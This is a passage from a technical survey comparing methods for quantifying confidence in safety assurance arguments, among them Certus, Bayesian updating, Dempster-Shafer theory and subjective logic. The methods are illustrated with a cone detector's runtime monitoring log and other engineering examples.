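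In the theory of qualitative capacities, a source of evidence gives one grade to "true", one to "false" and one to "true or false", which represents ignorance. The grades do not have to add up to a fixed total, but at least one must be "complete". Calculations use the minimum where a numerical method would multiply, and the maximum where it would add. Both operations depend only on which of two grades is higher, so nobody has to decide how much stronger "strong" is than "moderate".

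This has a surprising effect on repeated evidence. Suppose a clean window gives moderate belief in a claim and leaves complete ignorance otherwise, and a second clean window does the same. Dempster's rule is the standard way to combine belief functions, and its qualitative counterpart considers every way of pairing a grade from the first window with a grade from the second. Three pairs support the claim:

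| First window | Second window | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| True: moderate | True: moderate | Moderate |
| True: moderate | True or false: complete | Moderate |
| True or false: complete | True: moderate | Moderate |

The maximum of these results is moderate, so the second clean window has added nothing, and a hundred clean windows would count for no more than one.

Repeated counter-evidence has the same problem. If one violation gives weak disbelief, so do ten. However, clean operation cannot reduce the disbelief that a violation causes. After a hundred clean windows and one violation, the result is moderate belief alongside weak disbelief, so the engineer can see that the evidence conflicts.

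Engineers can avoid the problem by grading a body of evidence as a whole. They might decide that ten clean frames give weak support and a thousand from varied sites give strong support. This resembles Pollock's treatment of the two witnesses, and people must choose the boundaries between grades. That approach is reasonable for a design review, whose quality nobody can count, but it suits a runtime monitor less well, because a computer can easily count the thousands of similar observations a monitor produces.

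### Words and rules in Certus

Certus is a language in which engineers describe their confidence in words and write rules for combining those descriptions. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) prefer words to numbers because it is hard to justify accepting a confidence of 0.93 but not 0.92, and because an outsider may take 0.93 to mean that the system has a 7 per cent chance of failing. Diemert adds that two experts who would choose 0.62 and 0.71 might readily agree on a word.

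The 2025 version of Certus used a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 meant no confidence that the claim was true. The scale therefore could not distinguish a lack of confidence in the claim from a belief that it was false. Diemert's dissertation extends the scale to run from −1 to +1 and defines nine main grades: *reject*, *very opposed*, *opposed*, *skeptical*, *uncertain*, *low*, *high*, *very high* and *certain*.

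The scale combines two quantities from possibility theory. A claim's *possibility* is the degree to which the evidence leaves it open, and its *necessity* is the degree to which the evidence requires it. A claim is impossible at −1. Its possibility rises until 0, where the claim is entirely possible but nothing requires it. Its necessity then rises until the claim is certain at +1. Each grade between the extremes is a *fuzzy set*, a range of values with gradual edges. *High*, for example, fully includes the values from 0.5 to 0.8, and membership falls to zero at 0.4 and 0.9.

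Because the scale has only one dimension, conflicting evidence can look like missing evidence. In one of Diemert's examples, a *certain* subclaim and a *certain* defeater cancel out, so the claim above them is *uncertain*. An untested claim could have the same grade. Qualitative capacities distinguish the two cases.

Diemert applies the rules to a car's adaptive cruise control. The claim that the system does not reduce safety while disengaged rests on two subclaims: that it will not request braking or engine torque, and that it cannot affect the vehicle in any other way. If belief in the second subclaim is at least *high*, the conclusion takes the grade of the first. Otherwise, the conclusion takes the lower of the two grades. Weak justification can therefore leave some confidence in the conclusion, whereas under Hafver and colleagues' rule it would make the conclusion uncertain.

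Rules can also use the current value of an indicator. In the same example, a defeater states that the cruise control might have unintended effects on the car's electronics, and the manufacturer counts such incidents across its fleet. Belief in the defeater is *very high* if there are more than ten incidents in a year, and *skeptical* otherwise. With eleven incidents, the safety claim is *very opposed*. If the count later falls to eight, the claim rises to *uncertain*. Runtime evidence can move confidence in either direction, but only in the steps the engineers have defined. A hundred incidents have the same effect as eleven unless the engineers add another condition.

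If engineers do not choose a rule, Certus converts its nine grades to whole numbers from −4 to +4, averages the subclaims' numbers and rounds the result towards zero. Graydon's objection to arithmetic on Baconian counts applies here too, since nobody has shown that the step from *low* to *high* is the same size as the step from *very high* to *certain*.

The default rule also subtracts the scores of credible defeaters. This resembles Pollock's rule, except that the result can drop below zero. Suppose the test results give *high* support, or +2, to the claim that the cone detector is reliable, and the engineers are *certain*, or +4, that all the test images show daylight. The result is −2, or *opposed*, which means the engineers believe the claim is false. But testing only on daylight images is no reason to think the detector is unreliable. The default rule makes this mistake because it treats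 undercutting and rebutting defeaters alike, but engineers can write a rule that avoids it.

### Testing Certus on published arguments

Diemert tested these rules on 14 fragments of published arguments, on subjects such as drones, medical devices and the Large Hadron Collider. The fragments contained 110 reasoning steps, and Diemert found a suitable rule for each. The default rule handled 59 steps, other built-in rules handled 28, and 23 needed custom rules. This is good evidence that Certus can describe many kinds of argument, although Diemert alone judged whether the results were sensible. The test did not include indicators, so it does not show how well Certus handles runtime observations.

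A second study did include them, using a safety case for gVent, a medical ventilator that a team at the University of British Columbia designed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The project ended with a prototype, so Diemert invented the field data and some of the other evidence. The top claim initially received a grade of *high*, the minimum for using the ventilator. One indicator tracked how often the control software ran out of memory, with a warning level of one event per million hours of use.

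In the invented data, a fleet of 100 ventilators recorded one such event in its first 108,000 hours. This exceeded the warning level, and the top claim dropped from *high* to *skeptical*. The manufacturer told hospitals to stop using the ventilator or restart it every 24 hours. After the engineers fixed the software and repeated the necessary tests, the claim returned to *high*.

In the example, runtime evidence changed a decision, but less gradually than the nine grades suggest. At its rate of use, the fleet would need more than two years to accumulate a million hours. Until then, any single event would exceed the warning level, so the indicator worked much like a rule that allows no violations.

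The study also shows how a graded scale can lose distinctions. Before deployment, the indicator was zero because there were no data, and the rule treated this like a perfect record. When Diemert left out the system test report after the repair, the top claim became *reject*, the grade for a claim that is surely false, even though its support had only lapsed. Engineers could avoid both problems by writing separate rules for missing data and missing reports.

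Diemert completed the assessment in about four hours, which suggests the method is practical for someone who knows it well. Other people have yet to try it in a formal study. Diemert acknowledges that the central hypothesis, that words reduce subjectivity and misinterpretation, still needs testing with users.

### Grading the two-window log

Applying a Baconian count to the two-window log requires a list of doubts. Suppose the engineers identified five before deployment and eliminated four, leaving only the doubt that 18 frames are too few. The first window adds ten clean frames, but the count stays at four out of five unless somebody decides that 28 are enough. The violation in the second window raises a new doubt, perhaps that low sun blinds the detector, and the count becomes four out of six. If the engineers rule out this explanation, the count rises to five out of six. That fraction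 is higher than before the violation, although the original doubt remains and the detector's record has got worse.

The main difficulty for Hafver and colleagues' method is the amount of evidence. A detector that violated its threshold in one frame in ten would still have about a 15 per cent chance of producing 18 clean frames in a row, and about a 5 per cent chance of producing 28. After the second window, the chance that it would produce a record at least as good as the actual one rises to about 10 per cent. Hafver and colleagues do not set a numerical limit, but a cautious reviewer would probably call the claim uncertain at all three stages, even though the evidence grows stronger and then weaker.

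Suppose the engineers write a rule for Certus that grades the claim by the number of violations in the latest set of frames. The grade is *high* if there are none, *low* if there is one, *uncertain* if there are two and *opposed* if there are three or more.

| Method | Before deployment | After the first window | After the second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baconian count | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 6 |
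| Three-valued logic with strong knowledge | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Certus with the rule above | *High* | *High* | *Low* |

Certus records the violation as a partial loss of confidence, and it would give a window with ten violations a lower grade. But under this rule the grade depends only on the current window, so another clean window would restore the claim to *high*.

The engineers could instead treat each window as a separate piece of evidence and use the default average. *High* scores 2 and *low* scores 1, so the two windows average 1.5, which Certus rounds down to *low*. A hundred more clean windows would raise the average to about 1.99, which still rounds down to *low*. The claim would also be *low* if every window contained one violation. A detector with one violation in about a thousand frames, which easily satisfies the claim, would therefore get the same grade as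 one with a violation in every ten frames, which does not. A rule based on the violation rate across all frames would separate the two detectors, but the engineers would then be relying on a numerical count and using the verbal grade only as a label for it.

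## Probability, which counts violations and clean operation together

Bayes' theorem turns a count of violations into a degree of confidence, using the same rule for evidence for and against a claim. Each observation multiplies the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio in Good's confirmation measure, so a clean frame raises the odds a little and a violation lowers them a lot. A Bayesian keeps the resulting number and continues to update it, whereas Assurance 2.0 reduces the result to one of three values.

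Supporters of this approach also want a result they can use in a risk calculation, unlike a word such as *high*. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite the engineers' concerns about the rocket's seals.

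### From counts to confidence

Nobody knows the cone detector's true violation rate, so a Bayesian calculation starts with every possible rate and works out how plausible each one is. Let *p* be the long-run share of frames that are clean. The simplest starting point is a *uniform prior*, which treats all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any frames arrive. For a given *p*, the probability of a particular sequence of *c* clean frames and *v* violations is *p*ᶜ(1 − *p*)ᵛ, provided that the frames are independent. Since the prior is flat, the plausibility of each value of *p* after the observations is proportional to the same expression:

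*p*ᶜ(1 − *p*)ᵛ

This is a beta distribution, written Beta(*c* + 1, *v* + 1). Each new frame adds one to *c* or *v*, so a computer only has to store two counts, and the order of the frames makes no difference.

Two useful figures come out of the distribution. Its mean is the expected share of clean frames:

(*c* + 1)/(*c* + *v* + 2)

The other figure is the probability that the claim is true. The claim says that violations occur in fewer than one frame in ten, so this is the part of the distribution where *p* is above 0.9. With no violations, it equals 1 − 0.9ᶜ⁺¹. With one violation in *n* frames, it equals 1 − 0.9ⁿ(1 + *n*/10). For the two-window log, the results are:

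| Stage | Clean frames so far | Violations so far | Expected share of clean frames | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 18 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| After the first window | 28 | 0 | 0.967 | 0.953 |
| After the second window | 37 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.912 |

With the violation in the second window, the probability that the claim is true fell from 0.953 to 0.912. If the window had been clean, the probability would have risen to 0.984. If the violation had come first in the window, the probability would have dropped to 0.816, and the nine clean frames would then have raised it to 0.912. It would take 17 clean frames to offset the violation completely.

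### Confidence in a claim and the rate it is about

After 20 frames of operation, the expected share of clean frames is 0.950, the same as at the start, but the engineers now have more than twice as much evidence. The standard deviation of the distribution, a measure of its width, has fallen from 0.048 to 0.034, so very bad violation rates have become less plausible. The probability of the claim has therefore risen from 0.865 to 0.912.

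Someone deciding whether to operate the system may need to know both the confidence that it meets its safety limit and its expected probability of failure. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked twelve experts to judge a safety function. The group was about 90 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred, the limit for its safety category. Yet the failure probability they expected on average was right at that limit, because a small chance that the system is much worse than it seems can contribute most of the risk.

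They also show how to convert confidence into risk when an expert cannot supply a whole distribution. Suppose the expert will say only that the failure rate is below *y*, with a doubt of *x*. In the worst case, the rate is practically *y* if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most:

(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

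For the cone detector after the second window, *x* is 0.088 and *y* is 0.1, so the probability that the next frame is a violation is at most about 0.18. The full distribution gives 0.05. The bound is higher because it uses only one point on the distribution, and the gap becomes severe for rare failures. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, an expert who claims a rate below one in 10,000 must be 99.91 per cent confident in that claim.

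### How the wording of the claim changes the effect of a violation

The same log gives very different results for claims that tolerate different numbers of violations:

| Claim about the long-run violation rate | Before deployment | After the first window | After the second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one frame in five | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Fewer than one frame in ten | 0.865 | 0.953 | 0.912 |
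| Fewer than one frame in twenty | 0.623 | 0.774 | 0.587 |
| No violations ever | 0.950 | 0.967 | 0 |

The violation barely affects the most lenient claim. The claim of fewer than one in twenty becomes less probable than it was before deployment, because the violation outweighs all 19 clean frames seen in operation.

The last row needs a different prior. The uniform prior gives "the detector never violates its threshold" a probability of zero, because *p* = 1 is a single point among infinitely many. An engineer who considers a perfect detector possible must give it some probability. The table uses a half and spreads the other half evenly over the imperfect detectors. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright note that, unlike belief in a tiny failure rate, belief in perfection needs support of a different kind, such as a proof that the system contains no faults.

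After *c* clean frames, the probability of perfection is (*c* + 1)/(*c* + 2). One violation reduces it to zero, as a single failure did in Rushby's example of flight software. A defeater that refutes the claim has the same effect. Bayes' theorem therefore gives the all-or-nothing rule for a claim that allows no exceptions, but a gradual loss of confidence for a claim about a rate. Some of the disagreement over defeaters and probabilities is thus about how the claim should be worded. An engineer who writes "the detector finds all cones" but means "nearly all" will get the wrong response to a violation from either method.

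### Carrying the update up the argument

Engineers can use a *Bayesian network* to work out how a change in the probability of the detector claim affects the claims above it in the safety case. Each node is an uncertain statement, and arrows show which statements depend on which others. A table at each node gives the probability of its statement for every combination of values of the nodes it depends on.

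Denney, Pai and Habli (2011), in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, built such a network from part of a safety argument for a drone. The claim was that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle at which the wing meets the air. The evidence for this included wind-tunnel calibration of a sensor, an expert review of the formula and a mathematical proof that the software implements the formula. Each node had five levels of confidence, from *very low* to *very high*, each covering an equal range between 0 and 1. The network could therefore combine a measured 90 per cent confidence level for the calibration with a reviewer's opinion of the formula. Confidence in a higher node was centred on a weighted average of the confidence in the nodes supporting it. The weights were a matter of judgement, and the paper lists how to justify them among the open problems.

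Hobbs and Lloyd developed a method in *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation* (2012), and Diemert later extended it to include defeaters. A full probability table for ten supporting claims would have 1,024 rows, so the method calculates the rows from a few parameters. Each supporting claim or defeater has a weight *w*, and the reasoning step has a "leakage" *k*, the doubt that remains even when every supporting claim is true and every defeater is false. If the higher claim needs all of its support, its probability in each row is 1 − *k*, multiplied by 1 − *w* for every supporting claim that is false and every defeater that is true.

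Suppose the claim that the cone detector is reliable rests on its test results, and a defeater states that the test images show only daylight. With a leakage of 0.2 and weights of 0.5 for the test results and 0.7 for the defeater, all borrowed from Diemert's example, the table is:

| Test results are correct | Images show only daylight | Probability that the detector is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.80 |
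| Yes | Yes | 0.24 |
| No | No | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.12 |

If the engineers are 90 per cent sure of the test results and give the defeater a probability of 20 per cent, the probability that the detector is reliable is 65 per cent. If violations in operation then cluster at night and the engineers raise the defeater's probability to 50 per cent, the detector's figure falls to 49 per cent. If they confirm the defeater, it falls to 23 per cent. An open doubt can therefore lower confidence gradually while the engineers investigate it, which the three values of Assurance 2.0 do not allow.

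However, the final figure is too low because the formula, like the default rule in Certus, treats an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one. Confirming the defeater should only return confidence to its level without the test results, which is 0.40 here. Engineers can correct the figure by filling in the table by hand, with 0.40 in both rows where the defeater is true.

A network can also show how one discovery affects several branches of an argument. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) recorded who had approved each piece of evidence in an example safety case for a train control system. Their program detected that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report within three hours, so it reduced confidence in everything else that person had approved. Because the reviewer had approved almost all the verification reports, confidence in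 the top claim fell by 68 per cent. They suggest that indicators could trigger similar recalculations in operation. For example, an autonomous car's first encounter with Quebec's horizontal traffic lights might show that its earlier test drives were less complete than the engineers had thought.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to show that even a failed test may not be conclusive. In their example, software has about a 98.5 per cent probability of being correct before testing. A failed test lowers this only to 59 per cent, because the test oracle may have wrongly marked a correct result as a failure. If the engineers first establish that the specification is easy to test, which makes a good oracle more likely, a failed test lowers the probability to 36 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby invented these numbers, but the same reasoning applies to runtime monitors, where a reported violation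 refutes the claim "never violates" only if the monitor cannot be mistaken.

This example works because it includes the ways in which the software, the oracle and the specification depend on one another. The paper that presents it criticises Denney, Pai and Habli for deriving a network directly from the safety argument, because the argument does not contain this information. Someone has to work out the dependencies separately, which takes effort, but at least one company has found it worthwhile. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes preparing a GSN diagram for external auditors and a Bayesian network to convince the company's own safety engineers.

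### Updating the risk of a taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai apply Bayesian updating to the risk that the self-taxiing aircraft will run off the side of the runway. They model this risk with a diagram of the events that could lead to an accident and the *barriers* meant to prevent it. One barrier switches off the neural network when it can no longer follow the centreline, for instance because the runway markings are obscured.

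For this barrier, they count taxi operations on a wet runway at dusk in low visibility, and how many of them failed because the network did not switch off when it should have. The rest count as successes. The prior comes from 32 flight tests with 8 failures, which gives Beta(24, 8) and an expected success rate of 0.75. They also choose an indicator that allows at most two failures in ten operations.

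In the invented example, the operators then let the aircraft stray further before the network switches off, so that the aircraft clears the runway sooner. The count still uses the original requirement, because otherwise relaxing the barrier would also hide the resulting failures. Four of the next ten operations fail, which breaches the indicator. The distribution becomes Beta(30, 12), and the expected success rate falls to 0.714. The estimated probability of obscured markings rises from 0.05 to 0.067.

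Feeding both changes into the risk model raises the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations. The risk stays in the "low" category, but it is 1.49 times the approved level. Denney and Pai then suppose that the operators also delay the emergency brakes. The probability rises to about 24 per 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and breaches the safety target, even if no aircraft has left the runway. A breached indicator alone would not have shown how much either change raised the risk.

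The example has a weakness in how it counts successes. If the barrier was needed in all ten operations, the markings were presumably obscured in all ten, yet Denney and Pai update the probability of obscured markings as if they had been obscured only four times. Using ten would raise that probability to 0.095 instead of 0.067. If the barrier was needed only four times, it failed every time, and the six "successes" are not evidence about whether it works. Counting operation on empty roads as success causes the same problem for the cone detector.

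Their way of setting the prior also fails for the two-window log. They use the test counts directly, without adding one to each, so 18 clean frames and no violations would give Beta(18, 0). This is not a valid distribution, and their formulas would imply that the detector is perfect, with no uncertainty. Starting from a uniform prior avoids the problem.

The full method calculates distributions, but the prototype passes only their means to the risk model. For the log, it would therefore use the same value, 0.950, before deployment and after the second window, which doesn't reflect the evidence gained in between. Denney and Pai plan to pass on the uncertainty as well. They also acknowledge doubts about using such numbers for very rare events, and have not yet tried conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior consistent with what the engineers will state.

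### Ignorance and balanced evidence

A common objection to probability is that a single number cannot distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a detector might expect half its frames to be clean, and so might someone who has seen 500 clean frames and 500 violations.

The usual reply is to look at the whole distribution. It is flat in the first case, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and has a narrow peak around one half in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Ten more violations would sharply lower the first person's estimate but barely change the second's. *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (Duan, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, 2016) applies the same idea to Baconian counts, converting them to beta distributions to show how uncertain the stated confidence is. But eliminated doubts are not repeated observations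 of one rate, so it is less clear what the width of such a distribution means.

The reply works for the cone detector only if engineers look at the whole distribution, because the probability of the claim can also hide the difference between having no evidence and having evidence against the claim. Under the uniform prior, "fewer than one frame in ten" has a probability of only 0.10 before anyone has seen a frame, because the claim is demanding. After 32 clean frames and 6 violations, which together are substantial evidence against the claim, its probability is about 0.09. The beta distributions are easy to tell apart, but a dashboard that displayed only the probability of the claim would make the two situations look almost identical.

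The distribution also does not show whether its evidence still applies. If the manufacturer fits a new camera, or the fleet goes a year without passing a construction site, Beta(38, 2) stays the same until an engineer decides to discard or discount the old frames.

Some claims also have no rate to put a distribution over. "The list of hazards is complete" is either true or false, and no number of frames can settle it. An engineer can still give it a probability of 0.5, but that could mean either that nobody has checked the list or that two careful reviews reached opposite conclusions.

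## Belief functions and subjective logic, which separate disbelief from ignorance

Belief functions and subjective logic express confidence in three numbers, so they can distinguish a list of hazards that nobody has checked from one that two careful reviews disagree about. *Belief* is the share of confidence committed to the claim being true, *disbelief* is the share committed to its being false, and *uncertainty* is the share committed to neither. The three numbers add up to one. In that order, the unchecked list gets (0, 0, 1), and the disputed list gets something like (0.45, 0.45, 0.10).

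The split also distinguishes a claim whose support has lapsed from one that is probably false. Belief in the cone detector's reliability should turn into uncertainty if the manufacturer fits a new camera, and into disbelief if fleet records show the detector missing most cones. The probability that the detector is reliable falls in both cases.

The width of a beta distribution shows how much evidence lies behind an estimate, so it goes too far to say that probability does not distinguish a lack of knowledge from the effects of chance. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche (2015) report this as a common argument for belief functions in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*. Herd and Heinemann make a more modest case. They accept that probability theory can represent the same uncertainty, but value having it visible at every claim, with standard operations for carrying it through an argument.

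### Masses in a safety argument

Arthur Dempster developed the theory of belief functions in 1967, and Glenn Shafer extended it in 1976. Dempster-Shafer theory distributes one unit of *mass* over sets of possible answers. A claim is either true or false, so mass can go to "true", to "false" or to "true or false", which represents ignorance. Belief in the claim is the mass on "true". The claim's *plausibility* is its belief plus the mass on "true or false", which does not count against the claim. If the mass is 0.75 on "true", 0.08 on "false" and 0.17 on "true or false", the claim has a belief of 0.75 and a plausibility of 0.92. Diemert explains that these two figures can serve as bounds on the claim's probability.

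Diemert credits Cyra and Górski with being the first to apply the theory to assurance arguments. In their method, an assessor chooses a decision, ranging from rejecting a claim to accepting it, and a level of confidence in that decision. They ran a survey to determine which numbers to assign to the levels. The step from *high* to *very high* confidence differed in size from the step above it, which is evidence against averaging verbal grades as if they were evenly spaced.

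In *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019), Wang, Guiochet and colleagues developed formulas for arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. The formulas take into account how trustworthy each piece of support is, how appropriate it is for the claim above it, and how the pieces relate to each other. These relationships matter because several premises for one statement may be complementary or redundant, as LAAS, Guiochet's laboratory in France, notes in *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*. Wang, Guiochet and colleagues also surveyed safety experts to find suitable parameters for a railway safety case (*Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case*, 2018).

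Idmessaoud and colleagues refined this approach by giving each premise two parameters. The direct parameter describes how far the conclusion follows if the premise is true, and the reverse parameter describes how far the conclusion fails if the premise is false. With a single premise, the calculation is:

belief in conclusion = belief in premise × direct parameter

disbelief in conclusion = disbelief in premise × reverse parameter

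Suppose the claim that the detector finds cones reliably has masses of 0.8 for belief, 0.1 for disbelief and 0.1 for uncertainty, and it supports the claim that the vehicle slows down for construction sites. The engineers set the direct parameter, which scales belief, to 0.9. They set the reverse parameter, which scales disbelief, to only 0.5, because a map might still show the site if the detector fails. The conclusion then gets a belief of 0.72 and a disbelief of 0.05, and the remaining 0.23 is uncertainty.

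The reverse parameter lets engineers decide how much disbelief in a premise passes to the conclusion. If they set it to zero, a false premise leaves the conclusion uncertain, as in Assurance 2.0, which never passes "false" upward through an ordinary reasoning step. If they set it to one, all the disbelief reaches the conclusion.

Repeated multiplication also changes the result in ways engineers may not intend. If a fully believed premise supports the top claim through ten steps, each with a direct parameter of 0.9, belief in that claim is only 0.35. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that researchers who had used Dempster-Shafer theory tried another logic partly because multiplying fractions weakened or amplified confidence.

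### Dempster's rule and discarded conflict

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources about the same question. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns each product to the answer compatible with both. If one mass supports "true" and the other supports "false", no answer is compatible with both. The rule discards these products as *conflict* and rescales the rest to add up to one.

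To apply the rule to the two-window log, we first turn counts into masses, commonly by adding two imaginary observations that support neither side. The 18 clean frames from before deployment then give (18/20, 0, 2/20), or (0.9, 0, 0.1). The first window, with ten clean frames, gives (10/12, 0, 2/12), and the second, with nine clean frames and a violation, gives (9/12, 1/12, 2/12).

Combining the evidence from before deployment with the first window produces no conflict, since neither contains any disbelief. Belief rises from 0.9 to 0.983, and 0.017 remains as ignorance. The second window then produces these pairs:

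| Evidence up to the first window | Second window | Product | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.983 | True: 0.750 | 0.7375 | True |
| True: 0.983 | True or false: 0.167 | 0.1639 | True |
| True or false: 0.017 | True: 0.750 | 0.0125 | True |
| True or false: 0.017 | False: 0.083 | 0.0014 | False |
| True or false: 0.017 | True or false: 0.167 | 0.0028 | True or false |
| True: 0.983 | False: 0.083 | 0.0819 | Discarded |

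The products that support the claim add up to 0.914, which is lower than the earlier belief of 0.983. The rule then discards the conflict and divides what is left by its total, 0.918, which raises belief to 0.995. Confidence in the detector therefore rises after its first violation, because almost all the disbelief from the violation is multiplied by the strong belief from the earlier evidence, and the rule discards that product as conflict.

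Belief would still have risen, from 0.9833 to 0.9835, even if five of the ten frames in the second window had been violations. Over many windows, any steady violation rate below one half drives belief towards certainty, even though the claim allows violations in fewer than one frame in ten.

Rescaling can produce stranger results when sources disagree more strongly. In an example adapted from Lotfi Zadeh, two engineers investigate why a detector missed a cone. One assigns 0.99 to low sun and 0.01 to a software fault, and the other assigns 0.99 to a dirty lens and 0.01 to a software fault. Dempster's rule gives the software fault a belief of 1 because it is the only cause they both allow, although both engineers thought it very unlikely.

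Engineers could add the conflict to ignorance instead of discarding it. For the log, this would give roughly (0.914, 0.001, 0.085), so belief would fall after the violation. They could also display the conflict separately, which would help when the vehicle's monitor and a human reviewer disagree.

Besides the rescaling, the conversion from counts to masses is a problem because it treats a clean frame as testimony that the claim is true, when clean frames are common even for a detector that breaks its limit. With the illustrative violation rates of 5 per cent for a good detector and 20 per cent for a bad one, the second window multiplies the odds on the claim by only about 1.2, whereas under Dempster's rule the ratio of the plausibility of "true" to that of "false" grows by a factor of 3.7. Lemmer (2013) also warns, in *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*,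 that when belief functions come from reasonably accurate sampling, the results of the theory's calculations cannot be interpreted as frequencies. Lemmer concludes that people have probably often misapplied the theory to statistical evidence.

### Opinions and cumulative fusion

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, uses the same three quantities but ties them to beta distributions. An *opinion* consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a *base rate* *a*, the probability that someone would assign without any evidence. Suppose *r* observations support a statement and *s* count against it. Adding a constant *W* to the number of observations gives a total, *n* = *r* + *s* + *W*, and each part of the opinion is a share of that total:

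*b* = *r*/*n*, *d* = *s*/*n* and *u* = *W*/*n*

The constant *W* controls how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. It is usually 2 for a statement that is either true or false, which is why the previous calculation included two imaginary observations. Adding *a* × *u* to the belief gives a single probability. With *a* = 0.5 and *W* = 2, this probability equals the mean of the beta distribution obtained by updating a uniform prior with the evidence.

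*Cumulative fusion* combines opinions that rest on separate evidence, and for opinions made from counts it simply adds the counts together. In terms of the opinions themselves, the fused belief is:

*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁)/(*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

A source with lower uncertainty therefore has more influence. For the log, fusion gives (0.933, 0, 0.067) after the first window. After the second, the totals are 37 clean frames and one violation, and the opinion is (0.925, 0.025, 0.050). Belief has fallen slightly and disbelief has risen from zero, while uncertainty has continued to shrink because there are more observations.

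Cumulative fusion also loses information when sources conflict. Suppose a monitor reports ten clean frames, and a human reviewer of a different stretch reports ten violations. The fused opinion is about (0.45, 0.45, 0.09). A single trusted source that saw ten clean frames and ten violations would give the same opinion. Engineers can use the three numbers to tell disagreement from ignorance, but not from a single source's mixed record, so they need to keep the separate opinions as well.

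Adding counts is also wrong when two sources share the same evidence, because two people reviewing the same ten frames still have only ten frames of evidence between them. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, recommend averaging fusion for such cases, which does not treat the shared evidence as new. They acknowledge that engineers often violate the independence assumption, for example by calculating several metrics from one dataset.

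Their paper shows how to calculate an opinion for every claim in an argument. Each step needs two opinions about its conclusion, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. Their example uses (0.95, 0, 0.05) for a true premise and complete disbelief for a false one. Even with a belief of 1 in all the evidence at the bottom, the top claim gets only (0.86, 0, 0.14), because each step adds some uncertainty. With no information about the evidence, the top claim gets (0, 0, 1), so missing support leads to uncertainty rather than disbelief.

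Complete disbelief after a false premise is a strong assumption, though, because a map or another sensor might make up for an unreliable detector. Engineers can choose a milder opinion, but they have to justify an opinion for every step. Herd and colleagues list the effort of obtaining these opinions as an open problem.

### Skeptical and refuting challengers

Subjective logic also needs a way to represent defeaters, which have a different effect from additional observations. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) formalises defeaters as opinions that challenge other opinions, and introduces two operators, the *skeptical challenger* and the *refuting challenger*.

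Herd and Heinemann describe the refuting challenger as moving belief into disbelief while leaving uncertainty unchanged. A simple formula that fits this description is:

*b*′ = *b*(1 − *c*)

*d*′ = *d* + *bc*

*u*′ = *u*

Here *c* is the belief in the challenge. This formula is reconstructed from the verbal description, so the operator's published definition may give different numbers.

The skeptical challenger, as its name suggests, would instead move belief into uncertainty. Suppose the test results give the detector's reliability an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the engineers have a belief of 0.7 in an undercutting defeater, that all the test images show daylight. Applying the same proportion to each challenger gives:

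| Challenger | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Skeptical | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Refuting | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The skeptical result correctly represents the engineers as no longer knowing much about the detector. Under the default rule in Certus and the extended network formula of Hobbs and Lloyd, the same discovery counts as evidence that the detector is unreliable. Having two operators requires an engineer to choose between them, but it does not prevent this mistake, since the engineer might still choose the wrong one.

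### A runtime method for the cone detector

Herd and Heinemann combine fusion with the refuting challenger to update a safety argument while the system runs. They tested their method in a driving simulator with YOLOv8, a detector that draws boxes around the cones it finds in camera images.

The claim they update concerns the detector's performance. Its initial opinion comes from the test results, with the 2,334 detected cones as favourable evidence and the 106 missed cones as unfavourable, which gives (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008). Uncertainty is almost zero because the test set was large, but a large test set may still represent road conditions poorly, so Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty by judgement. Such test figures also call for caution because Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, found in experiments that single estimates of common performance metrics tend to overstate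 how well a model performs.

In operation, the monitor classifies each frame as clean or as a violation, using the rule that the two-window log borrows. After every ten frames, it converts the counts into an opinion about whether the indicator holds. The update equation is:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Here ω is the current opinion on the claim, ω_SPI is the opinion from the latest window, and ω′ is the result. The method first uses cumulative fusion, ⊕, to add the window's evidence to the claim. The operator ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, which turns disbelief in the indicator into belief in a challenge, and ⊠ then applies the refuting challenger. A violation therefore counts twice, once as an unfavourable observation and again as a challenge to all the belief accumulated so far.

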